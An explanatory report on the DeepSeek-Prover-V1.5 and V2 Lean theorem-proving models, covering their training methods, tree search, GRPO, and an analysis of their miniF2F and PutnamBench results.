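# DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and V2: Methods and Results on miniF2F and PutnamBench

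## What miniF2F and PutnamBench measure, and how a machine proof is scored

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V1.5 in August 2024 and V2 in April 2025, both with downloadable weights. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported that the model solved 63.5% of the miniF2F test set, a collection of school and olympiad problems. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported 88.9% on the same set, and 49 (later revised to 47) of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder collection from an undergraduate contest. Both percentages depend on how many attempts the model had at each problem, which was 8,192 for the 88.9% result.

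### A proof in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant: a language for writing theorems and proofs, together with the software that checks them. Here is a very small theorem, that if p and q both hold then q and p both hold, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis h that both are true, and it claims q ∧ p. Everything after `by` is the proof, which consists of tactics, commands that each carry out one step. While the proof runs, Lean maintains a proof state, which lists the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. At the start, the only goal is q ∧ p. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, q and p. The next line closes q with the right half of h, and the last line closes p with the left half. The proof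 is then complete because no goals remain.

In Lean, `sorry` can stand in for a missing piece of a proof. If the last line above read `· sorry`, Lean would still process the file, but with a warning that the theorem uses `sorry`. This is useful for sketching a long proof before filling in the details. But `sorry` relies on an axiom that, according to the Lean reference manual, can prove anything, so anyone scoring machine proofs has to reject every proof that contains it.

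Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs of their own, so Lean does not rely on them being correct. They build a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small core program called the kernel checks that term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a technical guide, an arbitrarily complex program can produce a proof without the user having to trust anything beyond the kernel. This makes Lean attractive for testing language models, because nobody has to read the proof or know how the model found it.

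The strong form of the guarantee covers only proofs that the user exports and checks separately. A user who runs Lean on a file also relies on the parser and other software that convert the text into a form the kernel can read. The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original English problem, so if the problem was mistranslated into Lean, a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes.

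Few proofs start from nothing. Mathlib, the library that the Lean community maintains, supplies definitions, proved theorems and some powerful tactics. How much work these can do is clear from a proof that Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, print in full. The problem, from the 1988 Putnam contest, asks for a proof that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with

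ab = xy + xz + yz + 1.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a proof of nine short lines. Its only idea is to choose a − 1, b − 1 and 1 as the three numbers. The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, proves that each is positive, and `ring`, which handles algebraic identities, proves the equation.

### The two collections

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 problems, split into 244 for validation and 244 for testing. Both halves have the same mix of sources and difficulty levels. F2F stands for "formal-to-formal", meaning that the input is a formal statement and the output is a machine-checkable proof.

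| Source | Problems in the test set |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | 15 |
| American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) | 45 |
| MATH, algebra | 70 |
| MATH, number theory | 60 |
| Other exercises (algebra, number theory, induction) | 34 |

MATH, a dataset of exercises in ordinary language graded from level 1 to level 5, accounts for more than half of the miniF2F test set. The usual description of miniF2F as "Olympiad-level" fits its hardest problems but not its typical ones. Zheng and colleagues solved 44 of the 244 test problems with a plain search over a fixed list of tactics, without a language model. GPT-f, OpenAI's prover at the time, solved 29.2% with eight attempts per problem. Geometry and combinatorics are mostly missing because they were hard to express in the proof assistants available in 2021.

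Each test problem is worth 0.41 percentage points, so V1.5's 63.5% is 155 problems and V2's 88.9% is 217, a difference of 62. The two evaluations used slightly different versions of the problems. The original statements were in Lean 3, an older and incompatible version of the language. Xin and colleagues tested V1.5 on a manual conversion to Lean 4, while Ren and colleagues tested V2 on a version that another team had since revised, and changed one more test problem themselves. A few corrected statements cannot explain a gap of 62 problems, but they could easily change which of two provers ranks higher when their scores are a point apart. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the 488 problems.

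Two doctoral students and five undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin built PutnamBench by formalizing problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition by hand. Each problem took about 25 minutes on average, and a second person checked it. The contest gives North American undergraduates six hours for twelve problems, and the median score is typically zero out of 120, according to the *PutnamBench* website. The problems extend well past school level into analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra, so proving them requires a much larger part of Mathlib than school-level problems do.

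PutnamBench has grown since its release in July 2024, so scores from different papers may have different denominators. It began with 640 problems in Lean, from contests between 1962 and 2023, and some earlier provers ran on a version with 644. By March 2025 it had 657, including problems from the 2024 contest, and the release that Ren and colleagues used a few weeks later had 658. The website now lists 672. Ren and colleagues ran all their tests on Lean 4.9.0 and left out nine problems that did not work with it, so V2 attempted 649. They kept 658 as the denominator, which makes little difference because the 49 problems V2 solved are 7.4% of 658 and 7.6% of 649.

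Those figures look poor beside 88.9%, but the starting point was close to nothing. GPT-4, with ten attempts at each of the original 640, solved only the 1988 problem described above, which the builders count among the easiest in the contest's history. In March 2025 the best prover on the public leaderboard had 8 of 657. (All of this is history by now: Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) has solved all 672.)

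Many contest problems ask the contestant to find and justify an answer, such as a number or all functions with some property, rather than prove a stated theorem. For miniF2F, Zheng and colleagues wrote the answer into the formal statement, and they conceded that proving a given answer correct is "at times, a much easier exercise" than finding it. In PutnamBench, where roughly 60% of the problems are of this kind, the answer sits in a separate definition, so a tester can withhold it or fill it in. Tsoukalas (2024), in *PutnamBench*, the forum thread that announced the benchmark, explained that his team filled in the correct answer before testing any system. On both benchmarks, then, the standard task is to prove a finished formal statement that includes any answer. The prover does not have to find the answer or translate the problem into Lean, so a score of 88.9% is not comparable to a student's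 result on the same contests.

### How many tries

A language model generates text partly at random, so a prover can make several attempts at the same statement and produce different proofs. The usual measure is pass@K, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of K generated proofs.

Suppose that a single attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K succeeds is

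1 − (1 − p)^K.

For small p, nearly everything depends on K:

| Attempts | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 3% | 27.5% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 56% | 99.97% | over 99.9% |

If a model proves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it will almost certainly fail within 32 attempts (pass@32) and almost certainly succeed within 8,192 (pass@8192), so the same model can score very differently depending on how many attempts it gets. Ren and colleagues report that the larger version of V2 scored 61.9% on miniF2F with one attempt per problem and 88.9% with 8,192, a difference of 27 points.

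Allowing 8,192 attempts at a problem is fair in this setting because Lean automatically rejects the failures, so nobody has to search for the correct proof, and any accepted proof is as good as another. But the large budget hides how much computation the attempts take. V2's larger version wrote about 6,750 tokens (words or pieces of words) per miniF2F attempt when it reasoned before proving, so a full run of 8,192 attempts at one problem comes to about 55 million tokens.

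It also makes comparisons between provers risky. In the thread Tsoukalas started, the mathematician Will Sawin warned against ranking methods by how steeply their scores rise with computing time, because the curves must eventually flatten and may cross after they do. He thought a comparison at equal computing budgets was sound, but equal K does not guarantee equal budgets. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that for provers that build a proof by search, one "attempt" is an entire search that may call the language model many times. Even among models that write each proof in one go, an attempt of 400 tokens and one of 6,000 both count as one.

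### Training against the checker

DeepSeek used Lean for training as well as scoring. It used expert iteration to train both models, which needs formal statements but no human-written proofs of them. The current model generates proofs, Lean checks them, and the developers add the accepted ones to the training data. They then train the model on the enlarged set and have it try the problems again, and it can now solve some that it could not solve before. For V2, each round focused on the problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. The method's weakness is that the model learns only from successes, so a theorem it never proves adds nothing to the data.

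Both models then went through reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also uses failed attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less computationally demanding alternative to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO compares each output's score with a predicted score, which normally comes from a second network about as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops the second network and instead has the model attempt the same problem several times, comparing each score with the group's average.

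For the provers the reward r is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. The advantage A of attempt number i, the quantity that tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Both teams used groups of 32 proofs. If 8 of the 32 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right proof scores 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right proofs and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

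Dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect on rare results. If only one proof in 32 is right, it scores about +5.57, and each of the 31 failures scores −0.18. When all 32 proofs fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the group, in the words of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, "teaches nothing". Problems that are far too hard or far too easy are therefore useless for this kind of training, and both DeepSeek teams avoided them. Xin and colleagues kept theorems that their model proved on some attempts but not others, and Ren and colleagues kept problems that were hard for V2 but within its reach.

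## DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: training, tree search and the tests of each part

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 has 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on one graphics card. It can write a whole proof in one go, as its predecessor V1 did, or work inside a tree search that reuses the valid opening of a failed proof. Xin and colleagues tested the training stages and the parts of the search separately on miniF2F, and their results show roughly where the model's 63.5% score comes from. Fine-tuning on machine-written proofs accounts for most of it, and reinforcement learning and tree search each add a few points.

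### Three stages of training

Much of the training data came from V1, which DeepSeek had released in May 2024. To build this data, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 exercises and contest problems from the web and had a language model translate them into Lean. They discarded statements that the model rated as poor and those with contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows. They found the contradictions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with `False` and having the model try to prove it. At least a fifth of the 712,073 remaining statements were still wrong, so the prover worked on each statement and its negation at the same time and stopped once it had proved either. Repeating the whole process over several rounds yielded 8 million statements with proofs.

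Like V1, V1.5 starts from DeepSeekMath-Base, a general mathematics model. DeepSeek first continued the model's pretraining on mathematics and code, with an emphasis on the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Metamath. The result is called V1.5-Base.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce worked examples, using about 9.6 million sequences. The theorems came from Mathlib, V1's collection, Lean Workbook (a large set of machine-translated contest problems), and the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet (371 problems from undergraduate textbooks). Expert iteration supplied more proofs. The developers then added two kinds of comment to the Lean code.

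One kind was reasoning in ordinary language. V1 tended to try powerful tactics on a goal until one worked, which gave it little practice in planning a proof. A much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder V2, therefore added a full solution at the top of each existing proof and a short explanation before individual tactics. V1.5 writes such comments when given one prompt (CoT mode, for "chain of thought") and only the code when given another (non-CoT mode).

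The other kind was the proof state. The developers inserted the states Lean reported at points inside each correct proof, and the model learned to predict both these states and the code that follows them. The tree search depends on this training.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 4,500 statements, each presented with both prompts. All of the statements came from the fine-tuning data, and the model could prove each of them some of the time.

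### Cutting a proof at its first error

A model that writes a whole proof at once must predict which goals remain open after each tactic, and one wrong prediction can invalidate the rest of the proof. Provers that write one tactic at a time can get the proof state from Lean after every step, but they need many more calls to the model and the checker. V1.5 combines the two approaches in a method that Xin and colleagues call truncate-and-resume. It writes a whole proof, keeps the part before the first error, and continues from there with the actual proof state in its input.

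One of their examples is a 1983 AIME problem, which asks for a proof that

(9x² sin² x + 4) / (x sin x) ≥ 12 for 0 < x < π.

The partial proof has shown that x sin x is positive and multiplied both sides of the inequality by it. Lean reports the remaining goal, 12(x sin x) ≤ 9x² sin² x + 4, and the search adds this goal to the prompt as a comment. The model then states that the goal is equivalent to (3x sin x − 2)² ≥ 0 and finishes the proof in one line with `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities.

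RMaxTS, the search algorithm, organizes thousands of such continuations in a tree. The root is the unproved theorem. Every other node is a proof state that some valid sequence of tactics has reached. A round of the search goes like this:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm moves down the tree, using the formula below, until it settles on a node to resume from. This can be any node, including one that already has branches.
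2. The model receives the theorem, the valid tactics that lead to that node and the current proof state, and writes the rest of the proof.
3. Lean checks the result. If the proof is complete and correct, the search is over.
4. If not, the algorithm cuts the new text at the first error and discards what follows.
5. It adds the surviving tactics to the tree, often as a chain of several nodes. Tactics that lead to the same proof state share a node.
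6. It records a reward for every choice on the path it took in step 1.

The obvious reward would be a finished proof, but that arrives only when the search stops, too late to guide anything. RMaxTS rewards novelty instead:

R = 1 if the round added at least one new node to the tree, and 0 if it added none.

Novelty runs out, however. A branch that produced new states early in the search will produce fewer later, and its old successes would keep attracting attempts for a long time. The selection formula therefore gives recent rounds more weight. At a node s, each option a is either a move to one of the node's children or a decision to resume right there. The algorithm takes the option with the highest value of

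Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a) + √( 2 ln Σ N(s, a′) / N(s, a) ).

If the algorithm has chosen option a at this node n times so far, with rewards R_1 to R_n, then

W(s, a) = γ^(n−1) R_1 + γ^(n−2) R_2 + … + R_n

N(s, a) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)

with γ = 0.99. The sum under the root runs over all options at the node. The first term is an average of past rewards in which each reward counts 1% less than the next one. The second is a bonus for options that the search has tried less often than their rivals. Setting γ to 1 gives UCB1, a standard formula for balancing promising options against neglected ones.

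Suppose an option has had 100 visits, the first 50 rewarded and the last 50 not. Its plain average is 0.50. With discounting, W is about 23.9 and N about 63.4, which lowers the average to about 0.38. Another option whose 100 visits alternated between reward and no reward averages about 0.50 with or without discounting. The two options score equally under UCB1, but the discounted formula gives a higher score to the one that is still leading to new states. Discounting also caps N at 100 however often the search returns to an option, so the bonus for a heavily used option never falls much below 0.30.

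Thirty-two workers share each tree. The algorithm provisionally records a reward of 0 for each round in progress, which steers the other workers toward different nodes.

### What each stage of training adds

Xin and colleagues measured the following with 128 attempts per problem and no tree search, using CoT mode for the two later models. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
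|---|---|---|
| V1.5-Base, shown three example proofs | 29.7% ± 0.5 | 9.7% ± 0.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.4% ± 0.4 | 15.9% ± 0.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% ± 0.5 | 18.2% ± 0.5 |

On miniF2F, fine-tuning adds about 50 solved problems and reinforcement learning about three. Xin and colleagues nevertheless claimed that reinforcement learning brought a "genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities". Earlier work outside formal proof had mostly found that it helps a model produce answers already within its reach. One way to test the claim is to give the models with and without reinforcement learning more attempts. If the training only raises the probability of proofs the model could already find, the model without it should catch up after enough attempts.

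On miniF2F it does not catch up. At 16 × 6,400 attempts (102,400 per problem), the fine-tuned model solves 57.4% and the reinforcement-learned one 60.2%, a gap of seven problems. But the paper's own ProofNet results point the other way. Over all 371 ProofNet problems, the advantage of reinforcement learning is 1.2 points at 128 attempts and 0.8 at 3,200, and at 25,600 the fine-tuned model is ahead, 22.9% to 22.6%. (That is a lead of a single problem, and with tree search the order reverses again.)

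Other researchers have confirmed the gain. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) reran both models on miniF2F and found 49.2% and 51.2% at 128 attempts. These scores are slightly lower than DeepSeek's, but the difference between them is larger. On another benchmark, *FormalMATH* (2025) reports the reinforcement-learned model ahead by 4.6 points at 1,024 attempts and 3.5 points at 3,200.

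He and colleagues also applied GRPO to the fine-tuned V1.5, using 9,600 theorems they chose because DeepSeek had not released its set. The resulting model clearly outperformed the original with up to 16 attempts per problem but did worse when both had several hundred. They attributed this to what they call rank bias: among the correct proofs in a group, GRPO usually raised the probability of those that were already likely and almost never that of the rarest ones, which matter most when the number of attempts is large. Their run was short and used a lower learning rate than DeepSeek's, so it doesn't establish what happened in DeepSeek's. Still, together with the ProofNet figures, it makes the claim of new fundamental capabilities look too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning helps V1.5 find more proofs with the same moderate number of attempts.

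Better data can improve the results considerably more than reinforcement learning did. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned V1.5-Base on proofs of more than 800,000 newly formalized statements, without adding any reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved 57.6% of miniF2F, against 50.0% for the finished V1.5 and 48.2% for V1.5 before reinforcement learning. The training still depended on V1.5, which had written the first batch of proofs.

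### What the tree search adds

Xin and colleagues tested the search by removing one part at a time and giving every version the same number of calls to the model. A budget of 16 × 6,400 means 16 separate searches with 6,400 generations each, or 102,400 independent proof attempts without search. All the runs below used the final model in CoT mode.

| Method | 4 × 6,400 | 16 × 6,400 | Problems solved at 16 × 6,400 |
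|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs, no search | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 60.2% | 147 |
| Search without the novelty reward | 58.2% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| Search without discounting (UCB1) | 58.6% ± 0.3 | 60.7% | 148 |
| Search without the proof state in the prompt | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 62.7% | 153 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that the three parts work only in combination, since removing any one of them loses most of the benefit. For discounting, a plausible reason is that without it the novelty reward keeps sending the search back to exhausted branches. The three reduced versions are within one problem of each other, so the table gives no reason to think one part matters more than another.

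The largest runs have no error bars. In the smaller runs, the standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.8 points, or one to two problems. If the large runs vary about as much, chance in the sampling could easily explain a gap of one problem but would be unlikely to explain a gap of six.

Luck also plays a part in which 244 problems are in the test set, and the totals are little help in judging its effect. If the search solved every problem that independent sampling did plus six more, a sign test would give about a 3% probability of a result this lopsided, assuming the methods were equally good. If the search gained ten problems and lost four, the net difference would still be six, but the probability would be about 18%.

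Tree search very probably helps by a few points when the budget is large. The consistency of the results is better evidence for this than any single gap. Xin and colleagues compared search with independent sampling 14 times on miniF2F with at least 25,600 attempts, varying the model, the prompt and the budget. Search was ahead in 13 comparisons and level in one. The comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same 244 problems, but ProofNet shows the same pattern. At 25,600 attempts there, search raised the final model's overall score from 22.6% to 25.3%, a gain of about ten problems. With only 3,200 attempts on miniF2F, search made no visible difference (55.0% against 54.9%).

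The headline figure of 63.5% also depends on mixing the two prompts. With search and 102,400 attempts, CoT mode solved 153 problems and non-CoT mode 145, but not all the same ones. Non-CoT mode does well when a powerful tactic can finish the proof by computation. CoT mode is better at problems that need a plan, such as showing that x⁵ = y² + 4 has no integer solutions, where V1.5's plan was to check remainders after division by 11. Splitting the 102,400 attempts evenly between the modes gave 154 problems, and doubling the total to 204,800, the 32 × 6,400 setting, gave 155, or 63.5%. Each of these last two steps added only one problem, which is too small a gain to support any conclusion.

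### V1.5 against other provers

V1 had solved 50.0% of the test set, or 122 problems, with 65,536 attempts per problem. V1.5's best result is 33 problems higher, but it used tree search and about three times as many attempts. V1.5 also scores higher without tree search, which is a fairer comparison. With 128 attempts per problem, V1 solves 46.1% and V1.5 solves 51.6%. With 3,200 attempts, V1.5 solves 54.9%, more than V1 did with 65,536.

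The strongest rival at the time was InternLM2-StepProver, also a 7-billion-parameter model, which writes one tactic at a time and always extends the most promising partial proof. *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that it solved 133 problems (54.5%) with 64 searches of up to 3,200 tactics each. Xin and colleagues pointed out that V1.5 needed only 3,200 whole proofs to reach 54.9%. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the scores are one problem apart, a tactic is much shorter than a proof, and the two teams used different Lean 4 versions of miniF2F. Such versions differ in more than syntax. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024), which describes InternLM's next prover, reports correcting several faulty statements in its version. Still, V1.5's best score is 22 problems ahead of InternLM2-StepProver's, and differences between versions are unlikely to explain a gap that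 large.

On ProofNet, V1.5 scored 25.3%, compared with 18.1% for InternLM2-StepProver. Half of the ProofNet problems were in V1.5's training data, but it also scored 25.3% on the other half. Its lead lasted about two months, until InternLM2.5-StepProver reached 27.0% in October 2024.

Xin and colleagues reported no PutnamBench score for V1.5. The benchmark was only a month old when their paper appeared, although Wu and colleagues had already tried it and solved 5 of the 640 problems. Nobody else seems to have published a score for V1.5 either, so the 49 problems V2 solved have no direct baseline from the previous generation. V1.5 is absent from the leaderboard that Lin and colleagues reproduced in early 2025, and Ren and colleagues compared V2 with two other provers on PutnamBench. The closest substitute is Lin and colleagues' own model, which shares V1.5's base and was stronger on miniF2F.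 It solved 7 of 644 problems with 512 attempts per problem, so V1.5 would probably have solved only a handful.

Lin and colleagues also tried V1.5 as a component in a larger system. They had OpenAI's o1-preview write a proof, reduced it to a sketch of intermediate claims, and asked V1.5 to prove each claim separately. This solved 76 of the 244 validation problems in miniF2F, compared with 158 for V1.5 alone, and only one of the 76 was a problem V1.5 alone had not solved. They dropped the idea, but a few months later DeepSeek built V2 around a version of it.

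## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: the method, the scores at two sizes, and later provers

V2 also splits hard theorems into smaller steps, but mainly to make training data. The finished model writes each proof in one go, without V1.5's tree search. The larger of V2's two versions has 671 billion parameters and starts from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model from December 2024. The smaller one has 7 billion and starts from V1.5-Base.

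### From a theorem to a training example

Ren and colleagues print the larger model's full answer to a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns integers 1 < p < q < r for which pqr − 1 is a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1), and the task is to prove that the only such triples are (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15). The answer consists of a plan, a skeleton of the Lean proof and then the complete proof. V2 learned this format from training examples that two other models had produced together.

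DeepSeek-V3 first reasons about the problem in ordinary language. Here the plan is to call the quotient k and find a bound for it. Since p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4,

k < pqr / ((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)) ≤ 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 = 4,

so k is 1, 2 or 3. There are no solutions with k = 1. With k = 2, p must be 3 and the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, which gives 5 and 15. With k = 3, p must be 2 and (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, which gives 4 and 8.

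DeepSeek-V3 then turns its plan into a Lean skeleton, a series of `have` statements that each end in `sorry`. A `have` statement introduces an intermediate claim that later steps can use. DeepSeek told the model to leave out the details because general-purpose models were poor at writing complete Lean proofs. The skeleton for this problem has four claims: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the theorem's own conclusion.

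Next, a 7B prover tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It receives each claim as a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as premises. For the third claim, it has to prove r ≥ 4 from the original hypotheses, p ≥ 2, and q ≥ 3. DeepSeek used a small model for this because the search takes many attempts. If the prover succeeds on every claim, its proofs combine into a complete proof of the original theorem. DeepSeek appends that proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make one "cold-start" example, so called because it prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

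DeepSeek kept only problems that the 7B prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces. This left a few hundred examples.

The olympiad answer also shows two limits of the format. First, its skeleton hardly divides the work. The proofs of the first three claims take at most about ten lines each, while the proof of the fourth, which restates the theorem, takes hundreds. Second, Lean checks only the proof, so the plan can contain errors. In ruling out p = 3 for k = 3, the model's plan arrives at (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, where the right-hand side should be 20. This error didn't affect the Lean proof, which excludes that case by a different argument.

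Kimina-Prover, a rival reasoning model that also appeared in April 2025, got its first examples by the opposite route. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers started with complete formal proofs and their ordinary-language counterparts, then had a general-purpose model reconstruct the reasoning that connected them.

### Training the two versions

Before the cold start, DeepSeek ran expert iteration in non-CoT mode because short outputs made each round faster. When a theorem was still too hard, DeepSeek added the claims from its proof skeleton as easier training problems. Each claim appeared in two forms, one with the earlier claims as premises and one without them. The second form is usually harder because the prover may have to rederive the earlier claims.

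DeepSeek applied this curriculum to the validation half of miniF2F and kept the test half for evaluation. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover together solved 220 of the 244 validation problems. The finished 671B model had 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved two. Ren and colleagues see the 220 as a sign that the decomposition works well, but that count is not comparable to a test score because the system had trained on those problems repeatedly.

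DeepSeek fine-tuned the 671B model on both the non-CoT proofs and the cold-start examples, then applied GRPO. Each round used 256 problems, with 32 proofs per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per proof. Early in this stage, the model's final proofs often departed from its plans, so DeepSeek temporarily added a consistency reward that penalized proofs for leaving out claims from the skeleton. Ren and colleagues write that the reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures.

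DeepSeek trained the 7B version last. It extended the context length of V1.5-Base from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, then distilled the 671B model into it by fine-tuning on outputs the larger model had generated during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also added non-CoT proofs from expert iteration to the fine-tuning data, then trained the 7B model with the same reinforcement learning it had used for the 671B model.

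The V1.5 paper tested the model with one part removed at a time, but the V2 paper does not report how V2 performs without the cold start, the curriculum or the consistency reward. Readers therefore cannot tell how much each contributed, and the change from a 7B to a 671B base model makes their effects even harder to separate.

### Results on miniF2F

The table gives the share of the 244 test problems that each version solved. The gaps are in percentage points.

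| Attempts | 7B, CoT | 671B, CoT | Gap | 7B, non-CoT | 671B, non-CoT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% | 3.3 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% | 6.8 | 68.0% | 73.8% | 5.8 |
| 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% | 6.7 | 73.2% | 76.7% | 3.5 |
| 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% | 6.9 | 75.0% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

Ren and colleagues write that the gap between the two sizes "widens considerably" as the budget grows from 1 to 8,192 attempts. In CoT mode the gap is wider at 8,192 attempts than at 1, but almost all of the widening happens in the first 32. From 32 to 8,192 attempts, the small model gains 6.4 points and the large one 6.5. In non-CoT mode the gap is smaller at 8,192 attempts than at 1.

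Counting unsolved problems gives the claim more support. In CoT mode, the larger model leaves 28% fewer problems unsolved than the smaller one at 32 attempts, and 39% fewer at 8,192 (27 problems compared with 44). It also needs far fewer attempts, solving slightly more problems with 32 than the smaller model does with 8,192.

The written reasoning makes outputs much longer. In CoT mode the average attempt is 4,488 tokens for the 7B model and 6,752 for the 671B model, compared with 443 and 762 in non-CoT mode. But CoT mode solves more problems with fewer total tokens. The 671B model solves 82.4% of problems with 32 CoT attempts, or about 216,000 tokens per problem, compared with 78.3% with 8,192 non-CoT attempts, or about 6.2 million tokens per problem. Some of this advantage may come from training, because the reinforcement learning was meant to improve CoT mode.

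Kimina-Prover was the closest competitor. Its 72B version scored 68.9% with 32 attempts and 80.7% with 8,192. Even the 7B version of V2 scored higher with both numbers of attempts, though by only three problems with 8,192.

The 217 problems behind the 88.9% score break down as follows:

| Source | Solved by V2-671B |
|---|---|
| IMO | 10 of 20 |
| AIME | 14 of 15 |
| AMC | 35 of 45 |
| MATH, algebra | 70 of 70 |
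| MATH, number theory | 58 of 60 |
| Other exercises | 30 of 34 |

V2 solves almost all of the MATH exercises, and 20 of its 27 failures are IMO or AMC problems. The AMC result is surprising, since AMC problems are generally easier for students than AIME problems. Ren and colleagues don't explain this result.

### PutnamBench and an anomalous row

These are the numbers of PutnamBench problems solved as DeepSeek first reported them, before outside checks reduced the 49 to 47:

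| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B, CoT | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| 671B, non-CoT | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 7B, CoT | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 7B, non-CoT | 11 | 15 | 23 |

In CoT mode, the gap between the two sizes on PutnamBench keeps growing with more attempts, from 13 problems to 23 to 38. With 32 times as many attempts, the 7B model solved only two more problems, while the 671B model solved 27 more. This likely differs from miniF2F because PutnamBench has many more problems that the larger model can solve only rarely, so extra attempts still help it. The results on ProofNet, the textbook collection, are more like those on miniF2F. The 671B model leads by 7.5 points at both 32 and 1,024 attempts, with scores of 37.1% and 29.6% at 1,024.

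The scores in the last row of the table include invalid proofs that a checking fault let through. In that row, the 7B model without written reasoning beats both the 7B model with it and the 671B model without it, at every budget. Neither happens on miniF2F or ProofNet. Ren and colleagues took the result as genuine and reported that the 7B model had solved 13 problems the 671B model had not. They credited reinforcement learning with the discovery of a new skill, using certain Mathlib functions for the sizes of finite sets, but the invalid proofs mean that the row is not evidence of it.

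### What the size comparison can show

The 671B model solves more problems than the 7B model, and its advantage is largest on the hardest ones. It is much harder to tell from the tables what the extra parameters contribute, because the two versions have different base models and the smaller one learned from the larger one's outputs. Distillation probably narrows the gap, since the 7B model received proofs it might never have found by itself. The 7B model's older base model may widen it. Separating these effects would require models of several sizes with the same pretraining and proof data.

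V1.5 and the small V2 are both 7B models built on the same base model. V1.5 solved 155 test problems at its best, using tree search and 204,800 attempts, while the small V2 solved 200 with 8,192 attempts. With a single attempt, the small V2 averaged 58.6%, more than V1.5 reached with 3,200 attempts and no search. Changes to the miniF2F statements explain at most a little of this improvement. V2's headline score is 62 problems higher than V1.5's, so a 7B model can make up 45 of those problems with better training and room for longer outputs. That training still depended on the larger model, which supplied many of the examples.

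### Provers since V2

V2 held the miniF2F record for less than three months. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists a score of 92.2% for Kimina-Prover's 72B model on July 10, 2025. That model used test-time reinforcement learning, in which training continues on the test problems, and made at most an estimated 42,000 attempts.

In August 2025, Lin, Tang and colleagues published *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a more direct successor. They reported that their 8B model solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, two points more than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with the same number of attempts. Their 32B model reached 88.1%, close to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best score with 8,192 attempts. When progress on human-written problems stalled, they generated synthetic ones of increasing difficulty. They also averaged several saved versions of the model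 to keep its proofs varied. Training the model to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages raised the 32B score to 90.4%. These results suggest that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's scores did not require a model of its size.

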